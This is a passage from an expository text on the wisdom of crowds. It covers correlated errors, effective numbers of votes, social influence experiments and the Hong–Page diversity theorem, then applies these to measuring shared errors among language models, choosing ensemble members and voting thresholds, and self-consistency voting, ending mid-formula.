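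The students had mostly struggled to find the right order of magnitude. Averaging the logarithms of their guesses and converting the result back gives the geometric mean, which was 132 for the population density. The geometric mean beat the individual guess in 77.1% of cases. The identity also holds on the logarithmic scale, where one extremely high guess has much less influence.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

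How much a crowd gains from more members depends on error correlation, the degree to which two members are wrong on the same cases. Suppose each of *N* guesses has variance *v*, and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum has two parts. The guesses' own variances add up to *Nv*. There are also *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of different guesses, and each pair adds *rv*. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

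*v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

The average of *M* independent guesses would have a variance of *v*/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of votes:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation | Effective votes from 10 members | From 100 members | Upper limit for any crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
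| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

However many members a group has, it carries no more information than 1/*r* independent members, where *r* is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, four independent members carry more information than a million correlated ones. If the errors at Galton's livestock show had been correlated at 0.1, his 787 guesses would have carried the information of about ten independent ones, and their mean would typically have missed by 20 pounds instead of 2.2.

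When the correlations between members are negative, a few members are worth more than the same number of independent ones. The three classifiers in the hand-worked AdaBoost example were each right on seven of the ten examples, and no two were wrong on the same one. The correlation between any two of them is −3/7, which makes them equivalent to 21 independent classifiers by this formula. Boosting is designed to produce negative correlations like these, while a crowd would have them only by luck.

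For votes, the formula describes how much the share of correct voters varies from question to question, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. In both mixed question sets above, the correlation between any two voters is 1/6, so no crowd has more than six effective votes. Yet a large vote is right on 80% of one set and 50% of the other. The effective number shows how soon extra voters stop adding information, but finding out whether the majority is usually right requires a separate check.

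#### Shared noise and shared bias

Members of a crowd can share an error in two ways. Shared noise pushes everyone's guess in the same direction on one occasion but may push the other way on the next, as bad light might at a livestock show. Shared bias pushes in the same direction every time. If all the guessers ignore the weight of the hide, for example, they will be wrong about every ox.

Suppose each person's guess of an ox's weight is 30 pounds too high from shared bias, with a further typical error of 20 pounds from shared noise and 60 pounds from that person's own independent noise. The expected squared error of the mean of *N* guesses is

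30² + 20² + 60²/*N*.

One guess is typically off by 70 pounds. The mean of 100 guesses is off by 37 pounds, and the mean of infinitely many would still be off by 36, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies independently from guess to guess.

The two shared errors need different remedies. Averaging in a second, equally large group that sees the animal in different light halves the 20² term, because each group has its own shared noise. The 30² term doesn't change if both groups have the same bias. Finding that bias requires comparing guesses with known weights, and it can then be subtracted from future guesses.

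The correlation in this example is 20²/(20² + 60²), or 0.1. The bias doesn't affect it, because correlation measures how guesses vary together and the bias is constant. A crowd can therefore have a badly wrong mean even when its guesses are uncorrelated and its effective number of votes is large.

In a yes-or-no vote, a popular leader can cause similar trouble. Suppose the leader and all the voters would each be right 60% of the time on their own, but every voter has a 20% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so the majority of a large crowd is almost certainly wrong too. A huge crowd's vote is therefore right only 60% of the time, no better than one person. Yet the correlation between two voters is just 0.04, which corresponds to 25 effective votes, and 25 independent voters would be right 85% of the time. If the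 chance of copying were below one sixth, each voter would be right more than half the time even when the leader was wrong, and a large enough crowd would nearly always be right.

### When people see each other's answers

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether people who see each other's guesses lose the benefit of a crowd. They put 144 students in isolated cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student gave five estimates in a row for each question. Between estimates, the students saw nothing of the others' answers for two questions, the group's mean for two, and everybody's estimates for the other two. Estimates within 40% of the truth earned money, and those within 20% or 10% earned more, so the students had no financial reason to conform.

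Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of guesses without significantly reducing the crowd's error. The true value also ended up farther from the middle of the guesses, so an observer had to include about one more guess on each side to enclose it than in the groups without feedback. The students also became more confident. Someone consulting such a group would find close agreement and high confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

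The error-minus-spread identity implies that if the spread falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average member's error must fall by as much as the spread. Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and confirmed that the individual students had become more accurate. In the extreme case, the people who guessed 80, 100 and 150 would all switch to their mean of 110. The crowd would still be off by 10, but so would each member, and the average squared error would drop from 966.7 to 100. But the agreement would mislead an outsider who treated it as independent confirmation.

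Influence can improve the crowd's mean as well. In 2017 Becker and colleagues reported a larger experiment, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. They worked in groups of 40 and gave three estimates for each question. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of their neighbours, and everyone had the same number of neighbours. In others, one randomly chosen person was visible to far more people than anyone else. People in the control groups saw nobody else's estimates.

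In the groups with equal connections, the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. Neither improved significantly in the control groups. The connected groups seem to have improved mainly because people with better first estimates changed them less, even after the researchers controlled for how far each person's estimate was from the neighbours' average.

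An example with three people reproduces this effect, in which influence helps when the accurate people resist it. The true value is 100, and the three guess 80, 100 and 150, for a mean of 110. If the person who guessed 100 stands firm while the other two move halfway towards the mean, their guesses become 95 and 130, and the mean falls to 108.3. If the person who guessed 150 stands firm instead, the guesses become 95, 105 and 150, and the mean rises to 116.7.

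In the groups with one prominent member, the outcome depended mainly on that person's first guess. When that guess was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%. When it was on the other side, the error grew. Across all these groups, the mean did not reliably improve.

The effect of social influence also depends on the crowd's initial guesses. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated people who are pulled towards both the group's mean and their own first guess. Their model reproduced the Zurich findings, and they concluded that influence is neither good nor bad in general, because the result depends on how accurate and how diverse the crowd is at the start. In Zurich, most guesses were too low and a few were huge, so the mean was well above the typical guess. Showing people the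 mean pulled their guesses upwards, which slightly reduced the crowd's error on a logarithmic scale. The same pull would have increased the error if the typical guess had already been right. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the distribution of initial guesses and the concentration of influence have to be considered together.

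#### Votes cast in sequence

People in these experiments formed their own opinions before they saw anyone else's. That safeguard is lost when people vote one after another and can see the earlier votes. Suppose each voter has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time and gives it the same weight as one earlier vote. Each voter chooses the answer with more support, or follows the hunch if there is a tie. Once one answer is two votes ahead, every later voter chooses it, because two votes outweigh one hunch. The probability that the correct answer is the first to get a two-vote lead is 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%.

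Later voters are therefore right 69% of the time, up from the 60% they would manage alone. But a majority of 101 such voters is right only about 69% of the time, compared with 98% for independent voters. The majority does worse because voters who copy others ignore their own hunches, and the group loses the information in them.

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found that seeing earlier votes can make individuals more accurate but their majority less often correct. In eight laboratory sessions, groups of about a dozen people answered 30 two-option questions. On the 25 questions that most people got right when they answered alone, independent voters produced a correct majority in 179 of 200 cases. Voters who could see how many people had already chosen each option did so in only 160 of 200, even though they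 were individually more accurate. In a second experiment, with online groups of up to 100, voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but showed no tendency to correct wrong majorities on difficult ones.

By Condorcet's reasoning, seeing earlier votes should help a crowd on questions that most people get wrong, since a large independent crowd is almost certain to fail on them. In the groups of 100, Frey and van de Rijt found correct majorities on 9% of such questions without influence and on 30% with it. The evidence is weaker here, because smaller online groups showed no such benefit and the experiments included few questions of this kind. In the laboratory, seeing earlier votes also raised individual accuracy on these questions from 41% to 57%, although the researchers' model had predicted a fall. They suggest that a few early correct votes may have led others to look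 at the right features of the problem.

The order of events thus matters more than whether people communicate. Frey and van de Rijt note that, in other studies, groups became more accurate when people could revise their votes after everyone had voted independently. Keeping the first round of answers also takes little effort, and makes it possible to compare the crowd's answers before and after discussion.

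### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity, that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. In their model, the solvers search for a good solution rather than average their guesses. They take turns, each starting from the best solution so far and improving it as much as possible, until nobody can improve it further.

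In Hong and Page's simulation, the solutions were 2,000 positions on a ring, each with a random value of up to 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, tried them in a fixed order, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers by the average value they reached when working alone. A team of the ten best reached an average of about 92.6, while ten solvers chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck at the same positions.

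Hong and Page also proved that if the pool of solvers is large enough, a random team of a suitable size does better than a team of the same size made up of the pool's best members. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that at least one solver can move on from any given solution except the best one, and that one type of solver has the highest average performance.

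For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. A type A solver can get from 25 or 50 to 100, but can't improve on 75. A type B solver can get from 75 to 100, but can't improve on 25 or 50. If all four starting points are equally likely, a type A solver working alone averages 93.75 and a type B solver 68.75.

In a pool of 1,000 solvers, about half of each type, the ten best are all type A, so together they still average 93.75. Ten solvers chosen at random include both types 99.8% of the time, and a team with both types always reaches 100.

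The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. As the example shows, the team of "the best" is one solver copied ten times. The assumptions ensure that this solver sometimes gets stuck and that a sufficiently varied team never does, so the conclusion follows at once. It gives no information about real experts, who are not copies of each other.

Thompson also pointed out that the original statement mistakenly allowed two solutions to have the same value. One solver could then move from the first to the second and another could move back, so the group could keep moving without ever finding a better solution. Requiring all the values to be different fixes this. Her remaining objection was to the simulation. She attributed its result to the random choice of the team, not to its diversity.

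The first objection seems right about the theorem, which proves that variety beats duplication, a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability". The simulation is harder to dismiss, since its ten best solvers differed from one another, and in 2019 Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation of its result. However, the ring's values were completely random, so the values at neighbouring positions were unrelated and an expert had little to be good at. When Patrick Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with less random values, they found that the result depended heavily on the randomness and that teams of the best solvers could perform better than diverse ones.

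Hong and Page's solvers have another advantage over voters because they can all see exactly how much each solution is worth. The group can therefore ignore any proposal worse than the solution it already has, so a weak member does no harm. In a vote, two weak members who agree can overrule a strong one.

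## Measuring how far language models share their errors

A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to measure how accurate a set of language models is and how much their errors overlap, before anyone builds an ensemble. The procedure is to record which questions each model gets wrong, compute the error correlation for every pair of models, convert the average correlation into an effective number of votes, compare the accuracy of the panel's vote with that of its best member, and then choose the ensemble's members. Only the first step requires running the models, because the others reuse the saved answers.

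### Recording the errors

Each candidate model answers the same labelled questions, and its answers are recorded as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the estimated number of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 questions.

The questions should resemble the intended task, including its format. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports results for the same graduate-level science questions in two formats. With free-form answers, there were some questions that no model answered correctly. With multiple-choice answers, this almost never happened, probably because at least one of many models is likely to guess the right letter.

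Test settings can also create patterns unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no such pattern in answers drawn independently from one model. But when a whole pass over the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, the model tended to get certain questions right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Using fresh seeds and rotating the order of the answer options guards against both problems.

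*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a way to detect some shared errors without labelled questions. Each question is turned into two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. In tests on models' written answers, it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, so it gives a lower limit on their number and cannot replace labels.

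### From records to effective votes

Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If they erred independently, they would both be wrong on about nine. If they are in fact both wrong on 17, the correlation between their records is

(0.17 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38.

For two models with different error rates *p* and *q*, the numerator is the share of questions that both get wrong minus *pq*, and the denominator is √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). This ratio, which statisticians call phi, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros.

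Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models read two sentences and judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, Kohli counted the most common answer from 100 people as correct. Over the 36 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. For nine models, the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) from the previous section gives 2.18 effective votes. Groups of five of these models would have 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would have 2.56.

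The raw counts also show that the models share errors. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items where they all agreed. A system that treats a unanimous answer as almost certainly right would therefore be badly overconfident.

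Kohli also estimated the number of effective votes for people, by drawing ten of the human labels for each item. Across three data sets, the people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes and the models between 2.2 and 2.5. But the comparison is biased in favour of the people. The correct answer was defined as the one most annotators chose, so the annotators as a group could never be wrong, while the models could all be wrong on the same item.

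### Whether models give the same wrong answer

A record of only whether each answer was right or wrong doesn't show which wrong answer a model gave. This matters for questions with several options, because a plurality vote can still pick the right answer when many models are wrong, if their wrong answers are spread across different options.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. If they had included questions that either model got right, two accurate models could have looked similar merely because both are usually correct.

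On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If a panel includes both models and both are wrong, that answer almost always gets two votes.

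More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A shared company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy adds less than company or architecture. Agreement rises by five points when both models are one standard deviation above average, compared with seven for a shared company and eight for a shared architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises.

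The agreement rate measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. It is not the correlation between their errors, so a rate of 60% cannot stand in for a correlation of 0.6 in the formula for effective votes. The rate could be 100% even if the two models were rarely wrong on the same question. On yes-or-no questions it is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

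The two measures are most useful together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Comparing the panel with its best member

In Kohli's study, a vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main data set and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%, a difference of two items out of 1,000. On the other data sets, the vote was less accurate than the best single judge.

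| Task | Effective votes | Best judge | Vote of nine | Vote expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

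These results may seem to contradict Verga and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models were better judges than one large model. Kohli argues that the results differ because the earlier work compared panels with the average judge. Kohli's own nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on the main data set, so their vote beat the average judge by 4.5 points but only tied with the best one.

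Which comparison matters depends on whether the user has labelled questions. Without them, the user can't tell which judge is best, and a vote protects against choosing the worst one, which was right only 64.4% of the time. A user who has them could pick Qwen3-32B and get the same accuracy as the vote from one call instead of nine. That user should choose the best judge on one half of the questions and test it on the other, since the top score on a particular set is usually partly luck.

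Weighting the votes hardly helped. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on the main data set from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree, without labels, lowered it to 70.7%. This method works poorly when judges are correlated because it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. Across all four data sets, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the vote expected from independent judges.

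### How low the error can go

The effective number of votes does not show how accurate a very large panel would be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a limit on that accuracy for yes-or-no questions under a simple model of shared errors.

They imagine that on each question every language model has a hidden score, and gives the wrong answer if the score falls below a threshold. The score is

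√*r* × *U* + √(1 − *r*) × *V*,

where *U* is a random number shared by all the models and *V* is drawn separately for each. Both follow the standard bell curve. The latent correlation, *r*, is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. If every model has accuracy *a*, the threshold is *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z* and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

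Once *U* is fixed, the models err independently, each with probability Φ((*t* − √*r* *U*)/√(1 − *r*)). The majority of an unlimited panel is therefore wrong whenever this probability exceeds one half, which happens when *U* is below *t*/√*r*. The chance of that is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)/√*r*).

For an accuracy of 0.7 and a latent correlation of 0.4, Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524. Dividing by √0.4 (0.632) gives −0.829, and Φ(−0.829) is about 0.20. Even an unlimited panel is therefore wrong about 20% of the time, only about a third less often than a single model, which is wrong 30% of the time. The table gives the panel's error for other accuracies and correlations.

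| Accuracy of each model | Latent correlation 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 80% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the models are interchangeable, as the formula assumes, no other way of combining the votes does better than taking the majority. The same mathematics is used in credit risk, where *U* might stand for the state of the economy and the errors for loans that default together.

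The latent correlation is higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong records, so using the record correlation in its place makes a panel look better than it is. At 70% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.4 produces a correlation of about 0.25 between the records. To recover the latent correlation from the records, a program searches for the *r* at which the bell-curve model predicts the observed share of questions that both language models get wrong. Statistics packages call the result the tetrachoric correlation.

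Kohli's nine judges had an average record correlation of 0.391, which at their average accuracy of 67.5% corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59. The formula then gives a limit of 28% error, and the judges' vote was wrong 28.0% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because Kohli's task has three possible answers and the judges differ in accuracy. Putting 0.391 straight into the formula would have given a limit of 23% and made it look as if more judges could still help.

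Turkmen and colleagues measured an average latent correlation of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found averages of about 0.6 between open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families. Eight newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were no more independent. On false claims, their average was 0.78 in a test of common misconceptions and 0.90 in fact-checking, although the second figure comes from only three measurable pairs of models.

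A single shared factor may not capture the worst cases, in which every model fails. Turkmen and colleagues' fitted model, which allowed each pair its own correlation, closely reproduced how often several models failed together on the medical questions. But on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that pairwise correlations understated how often every model failed at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so it is worth counting these failures directly. In Kohli's main data set, every model failed on 5.1% of the items, so no method of picking one of the nine answers could have been right more than 94.9% of the time.

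### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues proved that choosing the most accurate models is optimal if the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a model's value depends on which others are already in the panel.

The method builds a panel one model at a time, using labelled questions. It starts with the single most informative model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. This gain is the uncertainty about the new model's answer once the others' answers are known, minus the uncertainty that remains once the correct answer is known too. An exact copy of a model on the panel adds nothing, because its answer is already known from the model it copies. A coin flip also adds nothing, because knowing the correct answer doesn't make it any easier to predict.

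A rule that simply rewards disagreement can't make the second distinction. Turkmen and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts a model's overlap with the existing members from its informativeness. On the medical questions, which they had turned into true-or-false statements, the second model it selected was a small Llama model that was right only 66% of the time. Ranking by accuracy selected four OpenAI models in a row. The information method selected two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and then Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

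The gains were consistent but small. On the medical questions, five models chosen by the information method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, six models chosen by the method had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. In the runs for which Turkmen and colleagues list the chosen panels, the best single models had error rates of about 16.9% on the medical questions and 15.0% on MMLU, so the panels improved on a single call to the best model by less than a percentage point.

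Larger panels did worse, partly because the method looks up each pattern of votes in the labelled data and returns the answer that was most often correct for that pattern. With 13 models there are 8,192 possible patterns but there were only 8,000 labelled statements, so many patterns were rare or missing. The error with all 13 models was about 17.1%, higher than the best model's alone.

With few candidates, a program can try every panel on the saved records. Twelve models make only 792 panels of five. The best panel then needs testing on new questions, because its score on the saved records will be partly due to luck. Removing one member at a time is another quick check. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the vote more accurate. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more accurate than several others but shared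 many errors with Claude and GPT-4o.

#### Does it help to mix model families?

Many people choose one model from each developer, hoping that the models' errors will be independent. The evidence that this works is mixed. The rows in the table use different measures, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Correlation within families | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, right-or-wrong records | 0.44 | 0.39 |
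| Gorbett and colleagues, readings of internal activity | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Turkmen and colleagues, latent, medical questions | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Li and Hai, latent, items that should be rejected | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Li and Hai's reversed result comes from comparing models of different size and ability. After they adjusted for capability and task, the family effect was indistinguishable from zero. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

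Even a real fall in correlation may not much reduce the errors that two models share. Suppose two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of questions. Replacing one of them with a model that has a 25% error rate and lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 9.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The particular models' past errors are a better guide to whether they will share errors than who developed them.

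### Choosing how many votes to require

When a panel approves or rejects something, such as a program before release, shared errors can change the best number of approvals to require.

Suppose three reviewers each approve 80% of good programs and 25% of bad ones. Good and bad programs are equally common, and approving a bad one is four times as bad as rejecting a good one. If the reviewers err independently, requiring two approvals lets through 89.6% of good programs and 15.6% of bad ones. Requiring all three lets through 51.2% of good programs and 1.6% of bad ones. The loss, which is the share of good programs rejected plus four times the share of bad ones approved, is 0.73 with two approvals and 0.55 with three, so requiring all three is better.

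Now suppose that half of the bad programs have flaws on which the reviewers always vote alike. Each reviewer still approves a quarter of the bad programs, but unanimous approval now lets through 13.3% of them instead of 1.6%. The loss becomes 1.02 if approval must be unanimous and 0.92 if two votes out of three are enough. Unanimity does worse because it still rejects almost half of the good programs but no longer stops enough of the bad ones to make up for it.

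Li and Hai tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked mathematics, reviewing code, and spotting common misconceptions. They measured approval rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items, separately for those that should be approved and those that should be rejected. They used these measurements to choose a threshold for each committee and cost ratio, then tested it on the even-numbered items.

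A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the threshold from the costs and error rates, but assuming independent errors, lowered the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Taking the costs into account therefore produced 82% of the total reduction. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only about a further 3%.

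That gain probably isn't worth much effort for a routine task, but the correlations also made the predicted losses much more accurate, raising the share of variation explained from 84% to 97%. The correlations were hard to estimate because models that approved or rejected nearly everything had no measurable correlation, and 77% of the committees' correlation matrices needed adjustment before they were mathematically possible.

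Li and Hai also describe a case in which nine approvals out of nine are weaker evidence that an item is good than eight out of nine. This can happen when models agree much more often on bad items than on good ones, because a unanimous vote may then mean that the same trick fooled all of them.

### Why models share errors

Models might fail together because they learned from the same text, because they have similar architectures, or because some questions are hard for everyone. Errors in the answer key also count as shared mistakes, and this alone could make better models look more alike. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, they account for a tenth of the apparent errors of a model with a 30% error rate, but half of those of a model with a 6% error rate.

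Kim and colleagues found that company, architecture, size and accuracy explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in agreement, depending on the data set. They had no data on what the models were trained on, so the effect of a shared company may reflect shared training data, shared training methods or both. They note that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to correct.

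Kohli's study accounts for difficulty better. In predicting how independent judges would perform, it let each judge's error rate vary with how much people had disagreed about an item. Sorting the items into three levels of disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's 22-point shortfall, and ten levels explained 13.5%. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. But human disagreement would not reveal a question that was easy for people and hard for every language model.

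Numerical estimates let researchers separate a model's random variation from its average error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does this for 15 models making rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Once the average error on each item was removed, the errors of members of the same team were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But different models' average errors on the same items had a correlation of about 0.65, by measures that limit the effect of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the shared error by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause. The shared error could still come from similar training text or from properties of the questions.

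Gorbett and colleagues' probes made fewer errors than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 against 0.25. This suggests that much of the overlap is already present before a model writes its answer, which helps to rule out the explanation that models encode different knowledge but express it in similar ways.

Asking models to reason before answering has had mixed effects on how strongly their errors correlate. In Kohli's study, it raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Li and Hai found that reasoning lowered the correlation among 11 open-weight models on fact-checking and common misconceptions, but the results on code and mathematics were less certain. Reasoning had no clear effect among the eight commercial models.

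None of these studies trained models that differed in only one respect, such as their data, which would be the direct way to separate the causes of shared errors. The shared factor *U* in the error formula doesn't distinguish between the causes either, because it can represent a common misconception, a hard question or a wrong answer key.

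## Voting over answers from language models

A program can put a question to a vote by asking it several times, extracting the final answer from each reply, and returning the most common answer. The replies can come from one model sampled repeatedly or from several models that each answer once. Voting requires no labelled data or training, but the program must recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer, or it will count them separately.

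Sampling one model repeatedly and voting over its answers is called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The researchers drew 40 replies per question from each of four models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. They compared the vote with a single reply generated by always choosing the most likely token. Voting improved arithmetic for all four models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting also took about 40 times as much computation as the single reply.

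The usual explanation for why voting works, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones.

### Winning with 40% of the votes

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time. Whether a vote helps depends on what the model answers the other 60% of the time. The table shows how often a plurality vote is right in two cases, with ties broken at random.

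| Probabilities of the answers | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 40%, twelve wrong answers 5% each | 40% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 50%, two others 5% each | 40% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

In the first case, each wrong answer is only an eighth as likely as the right one, so the right answer soon leads the vote, even though most votes are wrong. In the second, the model is right just as often, but one wrong answer comes up half the time. Taking a vote over five answers is no more accurate than using a single answer, and larger votes are less accurate. More sampling can't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model gives most often.

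The second case is a counterexample to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples. As more samples are added, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. It can approach that share from above or below, as with the earlier mixtures of easy and hard questions.

### How concentrated the answers are

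Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested voting with 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion parameters. They drew up to 30 answers per question on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from two answers to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K and by no more than 1.3 points on any test. Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one answer is right, grew much more. On GSM8K it rose from 34.3% with one answer to 54.4% with 30. Most of the additional right answers were on questions where a wrong answer was more common than the right one.

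The correlation between two samples' right-or-wrong records averaged 0.78. Samples from one model don't influence each other, so this correlation comes entirely from differences between the questions. The model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong, so voting changes little.

Fortuna and Bertalanič turned this into a limit on what voting can do when there are two possible answers. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right on one question. A very large vote moves this chance to 1 if *p* is above one half and to 0 if it is below. The change is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is never more than 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this over all the questions gives

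2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*),

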